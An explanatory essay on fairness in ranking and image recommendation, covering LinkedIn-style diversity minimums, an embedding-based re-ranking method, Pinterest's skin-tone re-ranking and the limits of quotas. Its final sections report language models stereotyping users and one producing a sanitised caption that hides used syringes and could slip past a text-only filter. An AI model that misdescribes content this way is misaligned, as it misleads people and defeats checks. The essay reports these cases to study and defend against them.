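No other page with at least three women has a higher total score. If readers may look at only the first few pictures, the system can also apply LinkedIn's minimums of one woman in the first four places, two in the first seven and three in the first ten. In the table below, M is a man and W is a woman.

| Place | By score alone | At least three women | With LinkedIn's minimums |
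|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M 0.95 | M 0.95 | M 0.95 |
| 2 | M 0.93 | M 0.93 | M 0.93 |
| 3 | M 0.91 | M 0.91 | M 0.91 |
| 4 | M 0.90 | M 0.90 | W 0.88 |
| 5 | W 0.88 | W 0.88 | M 0.90 |
| 6 | M 0.86 | M 0.86 | M 0.86 |
| 7 | M 0.85 | M 0.85 | W 0.78 |
| 8 | M 0.83 | M 0.83 | M 0.85 |
| 9 | M 0.82 | W 0.78 | M 0.83 |
| 10 | M 0.80 | W 0.74 | W 0.74 |
| Total | 8.73 | 8.63 | 8.63 |

Replacing two men who scored 0.82 and 0.80 with two women who scored 0.78 and 0.74 lowers the page's total score by 0.10, or about 1 per cent. Spreading the women through the page doesn't change the total, but it increases the loss in rank-weighted utility, which gives higher places more weight, from 0.7 to 0.8 per cent.

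The amount of relevance lost depends mainly on the candidates. If the two added women had scored only 0.40 and 0.35, the page would have lost 0.87, or a tenth of its relevance. An aggregate rule could leave such a page unchanged and add women to pages where good pictures were available. It therefore never loses more relevance than a per-list rule with the same target, and often loses less.

The size of these losses also depends on whether the scores are right. Scores learned from clicks may undervalue pictures of women, since people in Kay and colleagues' study preferred pages that showed more of whichever gender dominated a job. If so, some of the apparent loss could come from correcting that error.

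### An early method for pictures

Counting women requires a label for each picture, and many pictures have none. In *Using Image Fairness Representations in Diversity-Based Re-ranking for Recommendations*, Karako and Manggala (2018) tried using a small labelled sample instead. Their 3,249 pictures came from the free stock photo service of Shopify, the e-commerce company where they worked. An image-recognition network turned each picture into an embedding of 2,048 numbers. They then separately averaged the embeddings of 291 pictures of men and 458 pictures of women.

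Their method adapts maximal marginal relevance, in which the next picture is always the one with the highest value of

λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × greatest similarity to a picture already chosen

where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much relevance matters. Ordinary similarity would penalise any two pictures that looked alike. Karako and Manggala instead compare how far each picture is from the two averages. For pictures p and q,

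similarity = −(|p's distance from the men's average − q's| + |p's distance from the women's average − q's|)

Suppose a picture already on the page is at a distance of 10 from the men's average and 14 from the women's. A candidate at 11 and 13 has a similarity of −2 to that picture, and a candidate at 14 and 10 has a similarity of −8. The second candidate is less similar, so it gets the larger boost.

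In the case study, the ten pictures nearest to a chosen photograph were all relevant but showed only men. After the new method re-ranked the results, they showed equal numbers of men and women, and nine of the ten were relevant. Ordinary maximal marginal relevance also produced equal numbers, but only six of its results were relevant. With a tenth of the labelled pictures, the new method still produced equal numbers, and seven of its results were relevant.

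The method did less well across 638 other searches. Women averaged 65 per cent of the men and women shown, against an ideal of 50, and many individual pages could have been far from the ideal in either direction. The method also guarantees relevance rather than fairness. Karako and Manggala considered only settings that reduced precision, the share of results that are relevant, by no more than a quarter, and then picked the fairest. A per-list requirement would instead fix a minimum for the group and then choose the most relevant results that met it.

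### Pinterest's skin tones

LinkedIn uses re-ranking with minimums for lists of job candidates, and Pinterest has published the most detailed account of a similar effort for its users. Silva and colleagues wanted beauty and fashion results to include all four of Pinterest's skin tone ranges. Before re-ranking, the system checks whether the rule should apply. It applies to a search for nail polish but not to one for home decor. Pinterest also applied it to the first home feed a new user sees, but not to established users' feeds, because those users may expect closer matches to their interests.

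Pinterest's first method was a round robin. The system sorts the suitable images into four queues, one for each skin tone range, and takes the best image from each queue in turn. The top four of these images therefore include every range if each queue has an image scoring above a threshold. Images without visible skin keep their original positions. If one queue runs out, the system skips it or merges the remaining queues into lighter and darker tones.

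A round robin takes no account of how much relevance each swap costs. Pinterest later replaced it with a determinantal point process (DPP), a method from physics that favours sets whose members are both useful and different from one another. It gives a set of images the value

2θ × (sum of the images' utility scores) + log det S

where θ controls how much utility matters and det S is the determinant of a table of similarities between the images. For two images with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s², which shrinks as they become more alike. Suppose that images with the same skin tone have a similarity of 0.9 and other pairs have 0.1. The logarithms are then about −1.66 and −0.01. With θ at 5, a second image with the same tone as the first wins only if its utility is more than 0.165 higher than its rival's. So the system will add a new skin tone at a modest cost, but not at any cost.

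The table shows some of Pinterest's tests on live users. Coverage is the share of lists with every skin tone among the top results, and changes in coverage are relative to the previous version.

| Change | Where | Coverage | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round robin added, 2020 | Search | +250% | Improved |
| Round robin added, 2020 | Related products | +270% | Neutral |
| DPP replaces round robin, 2022 | Related products | Small decrease | Clicks and saves up more than 5% |
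| More varied candidates, 2022 | Search | +14% | Improved |

These results suggest that a per-list requirement need not drive users away. Silva and colleagues suggest that the old rankings could have been more varied without becoming less useful. This is plausible for fashion, where many pictures of similar clothes suit the same search, but when few pictures are suitable, adding variety might make the results less useful. Pinterest also never treated the requirement as absolute. It measured success list by list, but when it switched to the DPP, it accepted slightly fewer complete lists in return for more clicks and purchases.

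Re-ranking can only use images that the retrieval step has found, so Pinterest widened retrieval in several ways. One method fetches extra candidates until every skin tone has a minimum number or the search reaches a limit set to save time. Another keeps a separate set of the best candidates for each tone, so that they aren't lost when the system merges results from its different parts. For related products, this raised coverage among the candidates by 8 per cent but in the final lists by only about 1 per cent. If Pinterest has no suitable images, neither method helps and it has to find or commission more.

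Pinterest (2023) later added body type to the signals that shape results for women's fashion and weddings, using software that had identified body types in more than five billion images. Pinterest (2024) then let people choose the body types they see, and reported 66 per cent more engagement per session among those who used the tool. The tool may not have caused the increase, because people who adjust their results may have been more engaged already. According to Fast Company Middle East, people can also refine beauty and fashion searches by skin tone and hair pattern. These filters help people who know what is missing from their results, but they leave the default page unchanged for everyone else.

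daily.dev, which summarises technical posts, reports that Pinterest replaced the DPP in its home feed in early 2025 with a faster method that compares items by their images, text and connections to other items. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest as saying that visually repetitive content is less engaging. Reducing visual repetition is a different goal from representation, because a feed can vary in colour, setting and subject while every person in it has light skin. The change to the home feed doesn't show whether search and related products still balance skin tones by default.

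### Removing demeaning items

Re-ranking for balance depends on what else is in the list. The system moves an acceptable picture of a male executive down only because the page already has nine others like it. A demeaning picture is objectionable whatever surrounds it, so the remedy is to remove it or keep it out of the results.

Herlihy and colleagues say that failing to detect and remove derogatory content is a main cause of representational harm in ordinary recommenders. Large services can't have people review everything, so they rely mostly on classifiers, which make more mistakes with borderline cases and with material unlike their training data. These mistakes are a particular problem for small or newly visible groups, since the training data may contain few examples of how people insult them.

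Suppose a search engine has 1,000 pages about a group and 100 of them are demeaning. A classifier that catches 90 per cent of the demeaning pages and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others removes 90 bad pages and 45 good ones. If each result list were ten pages drawn at random from those that remain, about 11 per cent of lists would still include a demeaning page, compared with about 65 per cent before filtering. Stricter settings would reduce the 11 per cent but remove more good pages.

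Removing unacceptable items can also make a list less balanced. In the earlier example of a search for "construction worker", the only three women on the page were swimsuit models in hard hats. Deleting those pictures removes the insult but leaves no women. The system therefore has to remove unacceptable items first, then check the minimum and look for replacements. If it checks the minimum first, it can pass a page that falls below the minimum after the removals.

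If nearly everything that matches a group's name is pornographic, there may be no good replacements, and the page may end up with two results or none. A search engine could try related phrases, such as the names of organisations that serve the group, or include suitable pages that don't contain the exact words. Either would be safer than restoring the least offensive of the removed pages just to fill ten places.

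A ban on mentioning a group can erase that group from a recommender's suggestions, even when nothing offensive is involved. Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest further searches for someone who had typed "outfits for women 50+", but told it not to mention the user's sensitive attributes. Its suggestions included "best fashion trends for professional settings", which no longer has anything to do with women over 50.

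### Thirty combinations and ten places

A rule that works for two genders or four skin tones becomes impossible to satisfy with enough groups. Two genders, five ethnic groups and three age bands make 2 × 5 × 3 = 30 combinations. A page of ten pictures, each of one person, can show at most ten of them, so at least 20 are missing from every page.

Covering each gender, ethnic group and age band separately is much easier than covering every combination of them. Five pictures can be enough, and ten can show five women, five men, two people from every ethnic group and at least three from every age band. But a page can meet all of these minimums without showing any older women, if all the older people on it are men.

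Three pages could together cover all 30 combinations, but a reader who sees only one page would still miss 20 of them. A company could instead set minimums for the few combinations that people most often stereotype or leave out in a given search, such as older women among executives. This requires a judgement about each type of search, and somebody will always be able to name a combination the company left out.

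The computation can also become unmanageable. Aird and colleagues reject one method for ranking with several protected groups because it builds a tree of size |G|ᵏ for every list, where |G| is the number of groups and k is the length of the list. With 30 groups and ten places, the tree's size is about 590 trillion. Silva and colleagues also found that a round robin becomes impractical as the number of combinations grows. Their first version for new users alternated between subjects, such as beauty and fashion, and prioritised the skin tones that had appeared least often. It raised coverage by 109 per cent, but a later version that dealt with skin tone alone raised it by 650 per cent.

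### Guessing who people are

Requiring a minimum number of women or range of skin tones in every list takes information about the people in the pictures but not about the user, which is one advantage of applying the same rule to everyone. Pinterest's software estimates the skin tone visible in an image, not the user's ethnicity. Labeling an image by skin tone also assumes less about the person in it than labeling it by race, although a wide range of skin tones doesn't guarantee a wide range of ethnic groups.

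Systems that adjust lists to the reader's presumed identity run a greater risk of stereotyping. When Herlihy and colleagues asked GPT-4o for fashion products for a 30-year-old recruiter at Google, the suggestions included a women's wallet and lip colour, though nobody had mentioned gender. When asked for self-care practices for a transgender woman, GPT-4 Turbo included hormone replacement therapy, as if every trans woman had had it. A company that tried to improve representation by showing people more of "their own" group could make similar mistakes in every list.

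### Overcorrection and sanitised output

Google's Gemini is the best-known case of a diversity measure applied without regard to context. In February 2024, Google suspended the model's ability to generate pictures of people after it produced the images of racially diverse Nazi soldiers that Kong discusses. A search engine is somewhat less prone to this error because it chooses from existing pictures and can ignore any with a low relevance score. But a rigid quota could still fill a page of results about German soldiers of the 1940s with film stills and people in costume. Pinterest first checks whether a search concerns fashion or beauty, which is a crude safeguard but keeps the rule away from subjects where it makes no sense.

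Language models can also make harmful material look harmless, which Herlihy and colleagues call sanitisation. They asked GPT-4o to caption a photograph of used syringes and to use a positive tone where possible. The caption left out the syringes and invited people to "join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet". Without the instruction about tone, the model accurately described used syringes and scattered rubbish.

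If a later filter checks only the text, it will find nothing wrong with the cheerful caption and let the photograph through. A demeaning picture of a group could reach someone's list in the same way, under a friendly description. Herlihy and colleagues recommend screening the input before it reaches the language model, allowing the model to decline an unsuitable task, and keeping an older, non-generative system as a fallback. A filter that compares each caption with its picture would also be more likely to catch the mismatch.
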